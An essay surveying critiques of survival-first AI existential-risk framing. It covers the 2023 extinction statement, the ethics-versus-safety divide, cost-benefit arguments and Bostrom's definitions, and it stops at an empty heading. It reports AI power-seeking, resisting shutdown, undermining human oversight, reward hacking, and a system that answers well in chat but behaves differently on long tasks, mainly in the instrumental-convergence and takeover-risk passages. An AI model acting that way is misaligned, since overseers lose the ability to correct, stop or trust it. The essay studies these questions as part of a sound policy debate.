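# Critiques of existential-risk framing in AI as partial to particular cultures and interests

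## What survival-first framing says and why it claims to be neutral

Survival-first framing is the view that preventing human extinction and loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) should come before the other aims of AI policy. Arguments of this kind moved from specialist circles into mainstream politics in 2023. Defenders consider the framing neutral because people need to be alive to pursue what they care about, whatever their views on religion, economics or justice. Critics reply that it reflects the priorities of particular groups, including rich countries, philosophers concerned with the far future, and the companies that build the most capable AI models.

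The best-known text in the debate is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by that day, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared that award and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed. Signatories from outside computer science included the climate writer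 Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. Several signatories worked at Chinese universities.

The Center kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice worry about the most severe risks. Commenting under the post *Statement on AI Extinction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, a supporter wrote that a simple sentence also makes it easier to assemble a broad coalition. Much of the claim to neutrality rests on such coalitions. They are good evidence that people with very different outlooks can endorse a concern, but signatories choose themselves, and even a long list of them is little evidence of what people who weren't asked think.

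### Some terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider and disputed definition, of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The wider definition includes disasters that leave people alive. For example, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human wellbeing worldwide. Authors differ on how much harm qualifies. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, though not necessarily killed, and assume that humanity could eventually recover.

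Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct advanced AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, concentrates on cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require an AI system able to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the access to do damage. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find even extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

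Longtermism is the moral view that improving the very long-term future is a key priority, because so many people could live then. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and deepfake abuse. By 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public register, held more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems had caused or nearly caused harm.

### Two research communities and their quarrel

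Two groups of researchers have supplied most of the arguments. AI safety began with philosophical writing about machines far more intelligent than people, above all by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how it then became a technical field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned concerns about such machines into five research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Effective altruism heavily influenced the field and brought to it the idea that preventing existential catastrophe is a moral priority for the long term.

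AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. Its researchers mostly examine systems already in use, in hiring, lending or policing, and ask who is harmed and who is accountable. They tend to trace a system's failure to an old inequality that it has absorbed and spread, whereas safety researchers tend to trace the same failure to a badly specified objective.

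The AI ethics and AI safety communities were hostile to each other before ChatGPT. In November 2022, shortly before its release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience in Austin that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks Aaronson exaggerated, though less than one might hope.

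The dispute over survival-first framing became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its letter drew over 30,000 signatures, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of that paper's authors objected within days: Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argued that the harms were already happening and blamed the people and corporations who deploy automated systems.

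The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell argued more bluntly that the letter advanced priorities that benefited the institute's own supporters, and said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

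The extinction statement followed two months later and prompted more complaints of this kind. Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety side, expected to find each camp telling the other to get out of the way, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. That is one partisan's reading of the literature, and the asymmetry could also arise because a group that believes it is losing attention has more reason to complain. Bristow and colleagues also report that ethics researchers feel safety researchers have belittled their concerns as "pet issues" and disregarded their expertise.

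Open conflict between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in the research literature. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to sort them by how they treat the other field. They found that 95.4% did not engage substantially with the divide. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, but the shares were only 1.48% and 0.34%, or roughly 26 papers against 6. The researchers hand-checked every paper the model first placed in an unusual category but only 100 of the rest, so the exact shares could be slightly off.

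Roytburg and Miller found a similar divide in co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers at twelve large conferences, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same camp. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps.

"Safety" and "ethics" are loose labels. Kasirzadeh, who studies the divide between them, signed the extinction statement. Bristow and colleagues call the idea of two opposed camps a caricature, and point out that both camps want stronger regulation and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. The common labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, because bias will be around for the foreseeable future and many people who fear a loss of control expect it within years.

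### Value, ranking and remedy

Part of the trouble is that people on both sides conflate three claims. The value claim is that human survival matters. The ranking claim is that survival takes priority over other aims when money, attention or law-making time is short. The remedy claim is that a particular policy is the way to protect survival.

A lawyer might represent people who lost their benefits because a fraud-detection program flagged them by mistake. The lawyer dreads human extinction as much as anyone and is glad that some researchers work to prevent it. But if parliament has time for only one AI bill this year, the lawyer wants a right of appeal against automated decisions, because the clients cannot pay their rent now and AI may never cause extinction. The lawyer also opposes a minister's proposal to license the few companies able to train the largest models, expecting the licences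 to entrench those companies without making the models safer. The lawyer can consistently accept the value claim and reject the ranking and remedy claims. Someone else might put extinction first and still think a six-month pause useless.

The 2023 extinction statement contains little beyond the value claim and a judgement that the danger is real enough to deserve high priority. It says that reducing the danger should be "a global priority", not *the* global priority, places it "alongside" other risks, and proposes no policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that it is crucial to address the harms people already feel. A person can therefore sign the statement without holding the survival-first view, so its long list of signatories is poor evidence for that view. The release also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens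 humanity's future, but those respondents might still have wanted their government to deal with something else first.

Hinton has gone further than the statement. In a remark that Häggström quotes, he called the possibility that digital intelligence replaces humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", while insisting that bias needs urgent attention. He ranked the two problems by seriousness but did not say that the lesser one should wait. The pause letter, by contrast, proposed a remedy, as did a later statement urging a ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reports that more than 2,000 people signed the later statement, from Bengio and Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist. People across political lines can evidently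 agree on a policy, at least before anyone has to implement it.

Unlike the value claim, the ranking claim depends partly on facts about how likely the disaster is and whether anyone can reduce the odds. Bristow and colleagues regard the likelihood of out-of-control AI as one of the root disagreements between the camps. Häggström argues in steps for taking it seriously: machines vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world are possible; people may build them before long; and unless their makers take great care, such machines may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. He admits that this is not proof but argues that ignoring it would be reckless.

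In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold claims, weak support for them, and little attention to politics or corporate power. They searched two indexes of academic publications, but a good deal of safety research circulates as preprints and blog posts, so they did not assess the field's whole case.

The other part of the ranking claim is moral. Two people who agree on the odds can still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of losing everyone against certain harm to people who are already badly off. Bristow and colleagues see this kind of difference between the camps, with safety researchers leaning towards the greatest good for the greatest number and ethics researchers towards those who carry the heaviest burdens. The argument from common ground helps much less here because, although nearly everyone's plans require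 survival, people may disagree about what to postpone for its sake.

A ranking of risks can also arise without anyone defending it. In the 2025 edition of their review, Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026 they narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but kept labour markets and deepfake abuse. They presented the review as a complement to broader assessments, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but an official who reads only this review will be left with an order of importance that Bengio and colleagues never argued for.

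### The charges

Critics bring six main charges against survival-first framing, and few of them bring all six.

- The concept of existential risk rests on longtermist values, because it treats the loss of humanity's future potential as the worst thing that could happen.
- Talk of extinction draws attention, money and law-making time away from present harms.
- Governments and institutions of the global North set the agenda, at AI summits and elsewhere, for countries whose priorities may differ.
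- Placing the apocalypse in the future erases the catastrophes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through.
- The demand that humans stay in control of AI expresses one culture's ideal of mastery.
- Warnings of catastrophe serve incumbent companies, which gain importance from them and may gain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford.

These charges concern different parts of the framing. The complaint about present harms is an objection to the ranking claim and doesn't apply to someone who holds only the value claim. The complaint about incumbents is mostly about remedies, and could be correct even if the danger of extinction is real and large. The charges about longtermism, mastery and past catastrophe are more fundamental, because they concern what "survival" means and whose survival people have in mind when they call it a shared value.

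The dispute now bears on law and diplomacy. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both contain obligations for developers to assess and reduce loss-of-control threats. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Britain's AI Security Institute warned at the same time that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

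## The case that avoiding catastrophe is common ground

Burnham's proposed compact depends on governments with little else in common being able to agree to keep AI under human control. Defenders of survival-first framing have a short argument for expecting them to agree.

1. If AI wiped out humanity, it would kill everyone now alive, about 8.2 billion people.
2. Nearly every moral and religious outlook counts that as terrible.
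3. People can therefore agree on preventing it without agreeing about much else, including whether it matters that many more people could live in the far future.

People can accept the second step for different reasons. A Catholic may object that God forbids killing the innocent, a utilitarian that billions of people would lose the rest of their lives, and a conservative that every tradition would end along with the people who keep it.

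Not everyone agrees that a future without humans would be catastrophic. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists reasons philosophers might give for denying it, such as that adding happy people may not make the world better, or that our descendants might suffer. But these views are about people who don't exist yet, and someone who sees no value in creating another generation can still think it monstrous to kill the present one. The view that wiser and more numerous successors would make up for the loss of humanity is harder to reconcile with the claim of common ground.

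Because so many people are alive, even a small change in extinction risk matters a great deal. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, from 2% to 1.9%. With 8.2 billion people alive today, it would save an expected 8.2 million of them. This is an average, since the policy would make no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000 and save everyone in the remaining one. The figure excludes future generations, but a government that already pays for vaccines and road safety would hardly need to count them to justify the policy.

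None of this shows that survival should come first. The best argument for that priority is that extinction is irreversible. As Grey and Segerie point out, humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards, whereas a parliament can repeal a bad welfare law. This is a good reason to act early, but repeal also comes too late for a claimant who has already lost a home. And although people have to be alive to do anything else, they risk death by driving to work or smoking, so they evidently don't put survival ahead of everything when the risk seems small.

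### A cost-benefit test without future generations

Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed version of the present-lives argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They advise longtermists not to ask governments for a longtermist policy. Such a policy rests on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, which many people reject. The premise also "overshoots", because if the loss really is overwhelming, almost any sacrifice today is worth a slightly better chance of avoiding it. A government might have to build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for them. It would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

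Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for safety regulations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Taking most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

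Shulman and Thornley consider a package of precautions, including prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They price these lives using the "value of a statistical life", which agencies derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. On assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

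This calculation relies on ordinary values, but its probabilities are open to dispute. Ord is a prominent longtermist, so a sceptic may feel that the calculation still depends on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley also cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI. They concede, however, that answers to a similar earlier survey shifted implausibly with the wording of the questions.

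The reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their most cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error.

AI safety and governance also account for only a small part of the spending that Shulman and Thornley propose, at most $10 billion of about $320 billion. Most of the rest goes to biological threats. On their cautious figures, the AI portion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction if Ord's estimate is anywhere near right, but no spending could achieve it if an AI catastrophe is close to impossible.

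Survival-first framing asks for more than the test supports. A programme that passes deserves more funding, but not necessarily ahead of everything else. Shulman and Thornley think the package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules, which gives it a claim to come before those. In a poorer country, the same method would give a smaller benefit per life saved, because people with less money can pay less for safety.

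Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by settling for this, because the best ways to prevent extinction also save lives in the near term, and spending beyond them has diminishing returns. A government could still build refuges to help survivors restart civilization if citizens were willing to pay for them. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

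Leaving out future generations does change how the risks rank, however. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. The first number matters to anyone counting present lives, so nuclear war moves up the list. Extinction also loses most of its special status. If deaths are all that count, killing 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 times as bad as killing 5 billion. Most people may be comfortable with that. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that they want extinction prevented but don't regard it as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction. The common ground therefore includes catastrophes short of extinction, and AI doesn't automatically rank first among the risks.

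### When present lives favour speed

Counting only people now alive can even be a reason to hurry. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy whenever

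(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

Bostrom's later models are less extreme. They include safety research that lowers the danger over time, and people's reluctance to risk the years they already have. In these models, waiting is often best, but usually for less than ten years, because some 170,000 people die every day. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the wait, even though critics usually cite concern for them as a reason to oppose the AI industry's plans.

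Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and doesn't offer the models as policy advice. Their results depend heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would deliver centuries of healthy life, and averaging hides who bears the risk. At odds near the 97% cut-off, almost everyone who might have had 40 more years would lose them for a slim chance at 1,400. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

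Shulman and Thornley, like Bostrom, count the people now alive, but they consider safety research, which costs taxpayers money, while Bostrom considers a delay, which on his assumptions would lead to deaths. The case for a very long pause may therefore depend on future generations in a way that the case for safety research does not.

### Doubting the probability, or rejecting the values

Agreeing that catastrophe should be avoided doesn't settle what to do, which also depends on how probable the catastrophe is and whether a remedy would work. The table below assumes a remedy that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. The last column shows how long it takes for as many people to die in the ordinary course of things as the remedy would be expected to save, using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

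| Chance of extinction | Expected present lives saved | Ordinary deaths over |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 million | 16 months |
| 1% | 8.2 million | 7 weeks |
| 0.01% | 82,000 | half a day |
| 0.0001% | 820 | 7 minutes |

Two people with identical values will want very different policies if one believes the top row and the other the bottom one.

Thorstad (2026) challenges a leading argument for a high probability of catastrophe. The argument begins with the observation that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system trying to cure cancer or make money will do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Systems with very different goals may therefore all seek power over people, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Thorstad replies that the usefulness of power doesn't show that an agent will pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently.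 He writes that money would be useful to him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Defenders of the argument have two ways to fill the gap, and Thorstad finds both inadequate. The informal way is to argue that training can instil the wrong goal, as it has in some real systems. One system learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none shows an error nearly as severe as a catastrophe would require. Language models are much better at interpreting what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

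The formal argument relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Staying switched on usually leaves more options open than shutting down, so most ways of rearranging the values a system places on the possible outcomes favour staying on. Thorstad objects that counting possible values is a poor guide to which ones training will produce. Most people would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't luck, even though the opposite preference is possible in principle. He also points out that a system can avoid being shut down without trying to take over the world.

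These are good objections to particular arguments, but an unproven danger may still be large. The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence because a system can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently on a long task that rewards high scores.

Paul Christiano gave a far more alarming assessment in November 2026. He heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months earlier. In lectures in Toronto, he said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that if development continued at full speed it would be "something like a coin flip", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. The following week, he said on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, according to Constantin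 (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Ord's 10% for a century averages about 0.1% a year, so Christiano's figure for the coming year is roughly a hundred times higher. The two estimates are of slightly different events. Christiano is estimating the chance of a takeover, meaning that AI systems are in charge and no human can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would regard the end of human self-determination as terrible even if they survived. Counting present lives captures only part of that loss, and people with different outlooks may disagree more about the rest.

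One of Christiano's reasons was that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. This is strong evidence of what AI can do, but Thorstad's doubts are mainly about what AI systems would aim at, so they could agree on the mathematics and still disagree widely about those aims. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

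People who share his fears might also disagree with his remedy. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if the leading companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary with stolen methods could race ahead. He admits that few people hold this view.

One way to tell whether critics dispute the probability of catastrophe or the values behind the concern is to ask what they would do if the risk really were 10%. Thorstad writes that doubts about speculative threats make it relatively more attractive to work on poverty, global health and climate change, which implies that better evidence for the threat would shift his priorities toward it. A critic who believes that people already suffering injustice have the first claim on public effort might not change priorities at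 all. Many people's priorities may have little to do with the odds. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) lowered the probability at which Americans said extinction should become the top priority, but found that their actual priorities stayed the same.

### The coalitions of 2025

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum*, presented it as a minimum. He argued that nations unable to agree on what they want from AI can at least agree on what it must never do (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

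More than 200 prominent people signed the call at its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The list later grew past 300 and included 11 former heads of state and ministers. But the call covers much more than survival, naming disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics. Someone who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could sign it for the sake of children or jobs, which probably explains some of the breadth of its support. Governments are taking longer to agree. Burnham plans to pursue his compact in 2027, after the call's deadline.

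The second statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October, was the call to ban superintelligence that Bannon and Hinton signed. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

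Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 extinction statement, but none of them signed this one. They may have disagreed with it, not been asked, or had some other reason. Even so, the heads of the leading companies endorsed a concern that required nothing of them, but not a ban on what they are trying to build.

The signatories are so varied that it is hard to maintain that only longtermists or Silicon Valley engineers worry about superintelligence. But the list doesn't show how likely each of them thought a catastrophe was, or what they would give up to reduce the risk. The demand for public buy-in, for example, might attract someone who doesn't expect a catastrophe but resents a few companies deciding the matter alone. The signatories also didn't have to agree on how much scientific consensus is enough, who would enforce the ban, or what should happen to a country that ignored it.

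## The charge that the concept rests on longtermist values

People could sign the statements of 2025 without agreeing on humanity's purpose. Accepting the term "existential risk", under which researchers had studied such dangers for two decades, requires more agreement than signing those statements did. The term covers some futures in which nobody dies early and excludes some disasters that would kill a great many people. Critics argue that only someone with longtermist values would define it this way, and that a government that adopts the term also adopts those values.

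### How Bostrom's definition works

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning they would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

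Bostrom counts some non-fatal harms as "terminal". For a single person, his examples include permanent brain damage and a life sentence in prison, which leave the victim alive but unable to live the life they hoped for. He then extends the idea to the whole species. A prisoner can tell us what the sentence took away, but eight billion people have no joint plan that a disaster could ruin, so somebody has to decide what humanity's potential is.

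In 2002 Bostrom's answer was "posthumanity", a future of beings with far greater abilities than ours. He named four kinds of existential disaster:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, for example because of an engineered virus or a superintelligence with the wrong goals.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never become posthuman.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realizes only a sliver of what was possible and desirable, perhaps under a repressive world government.
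- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization slowly loses nearly everything we value.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace how Nick Bostrom refined the concept of existential risk in 2013. He defined humanity's potential as reaching "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature", and counted a permanent plateau short of it as an existential catastrophe.

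Cremer and Kemp point out that the concept puts a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years, without any major new technology, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone soon. Two things in one category needn't be equally bad, but anyone who simply adds up lives will see almost no difference between these two. A billion years at today's population comes to about 10¹⁷ lives, while one of Bostrom's estimates for a civilization that spreads through space and runs simulated minds is 10⁵⁸ lives.

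Disasters from which humanity recovers fall outside the definition, however many people they kill. Bostrom says that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, and he classes a ten-year Nazi-style empire as an endurable risk. He insists that "endurable" doesn't mean acceptable and that such events would be horrible. But he also calls the worst disasters of the past, including the world wars, smallpox and AIDS, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they barely changed the total of human happiness and suffering or the fate of the species. This passage gives strong support to critics who think longtermism devalues the past and the present.

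The definition also concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. If wiser successors gradually replaced people, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom does count a superintelligence that wipes out humanity by mistake as a bang. Still, "existential risk" is both broader and narrower than "human extinction", which is a good reason not to use them as synonyms.

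Bostrom thought crunches, the most contentious category, were much less likely than bangs, and he advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking. His examples of crunches still show how much the idea of "potential" depends on judgement. One is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and permanently stops technological progress. Many of its members would presumably regard that as humanity fulfilling its potential.

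### What large future populations add

A definition only sorts outcomes. Ranking policies also requires judging how much each outcome matters, and the number of future people enters the argument at this step. Cremer and Kemp cite researcher Jason Matheny's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 10 billion future lives. It would therefore be better than preventing with certainty a disaster that killed 5 billion people but from which the survivors fully recovered.

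Even people who accept the values needn't accept this conclusion, because it also depends on what happens after the present danger. A forum summary of *High Risk, Low Reward* describes a simple model in which the future is worth much less. Suppose every century has the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of extinction. Getting through this century is then worth *v*/*r* in expectation, counting this century and everything after it. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

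*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 1%, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also means humanity probably won't last as long. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

To recover the enormous expected number of future people, a longtermist has to argue that the danger is temporary, so that humanity can expect to last for millions of years if it survives the next century or two. This prediction may be true, but a reader can doubt it while caring as much about future people as Bostrom does.

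### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp make the most thorough case that the field's values are built into its science. They wrote it from inside the field. When Cremer and Kemp circulated the first version in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They think it overdue that scholars study extinction seriously. Their quarrel is with what they call the techno-utopian approach, which has three strands:

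- Transhumanism holds that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human form, for example as enhanced or digital beings.
- Total utilitarianism seeks the largest possible sum of wellbeing, so creating more happy people is a way of making the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run.

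If posthuman lives could be wonderful and unimaginably numerous, and their combined value should guide our choices, then failing to bring them about is a catastrophe that people alive today have an overwhelming duty to prevent. Cremer and Kemp call this approach an ideal type and accept that few authors hold every part of it. They find it in the field's most cited papers and best-known books, and report that rival frameworks have had far less influence.

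Cremer and Kemp call the approach unrepresentative because each of its strands is a minority view and the combination must be rarer still. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only some of those. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures are suggestive at best. The second survey covers only one organization's members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people outside it would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They argue that relying on one unusual view is risky when people are so uncertain about morality, though they say that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view wrong.

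The charge of being undemocratic is about power. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Their ideas have reached a report by the UN secretary-general, and Boris Johnson cited Ord as prime minister. A few very rich donors pay for much of the work. Cremer and Kemp report the following, with the Open Philanthropy totals as of 1 December 2021:

| Donor | Money or role |
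|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute |
| Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency billionaire | support for the institute's $25 million AI safety programme |
| Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire | co-founder of the Cambridge centre |
| Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz | $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, over $37 million for global catastrophic risks |

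They warn that the list is incomplete and that not all of the AI money went to existential risk. The list does show that the field depended on a handful of people, but it can't show that their view of the far future decided which projects got funded, since someone who cares only about people alive today would also pay for pandemic preparedness.

### Values in a neutral definition

Ord's book *The Precipice* defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which looks more neutral. Ord doesn't say what that potential is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about what to do with the future.

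Cremer and Kemp reply that Ord can't leave the question of what humanity's potential is until after we have made it safe, because we can't tell whether it is safe until we know what it is. Avoiding dystopias, for instance, requires some idea of what makes a society dystopian. They also suspect that Ord has already assumed an answer. He dwells on transhumanist expansion into space in his last chapter, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They argue that people who mainly value virtue, freedom or equality may see no reason to abhor a future without industry.

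A commenter under Cremer's forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) expected nearly half of all children to die in a world where civilization had collapsed, and called that abhorrent. This shows that one can dread collapse without any interest in posthumans or cosmic populations. But the objection is to children dying, so it doesn't support the claim that a healthy, peaceful society with static technology would be a catastrophe.

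The circularity objection is strongest against the parts of the definition that go beyond extinction. Ord could answer that we don't need a full account of our potential to know that some events would destroy most versions of it, and Cremer and Kemp largely grant this for asteroid strikes and for extinction generally. They expect most people to agree that extinction should be avoided. The disagreement is over which of the possible futures with people in them are worth protecting.

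### Remedies, and the argument about them

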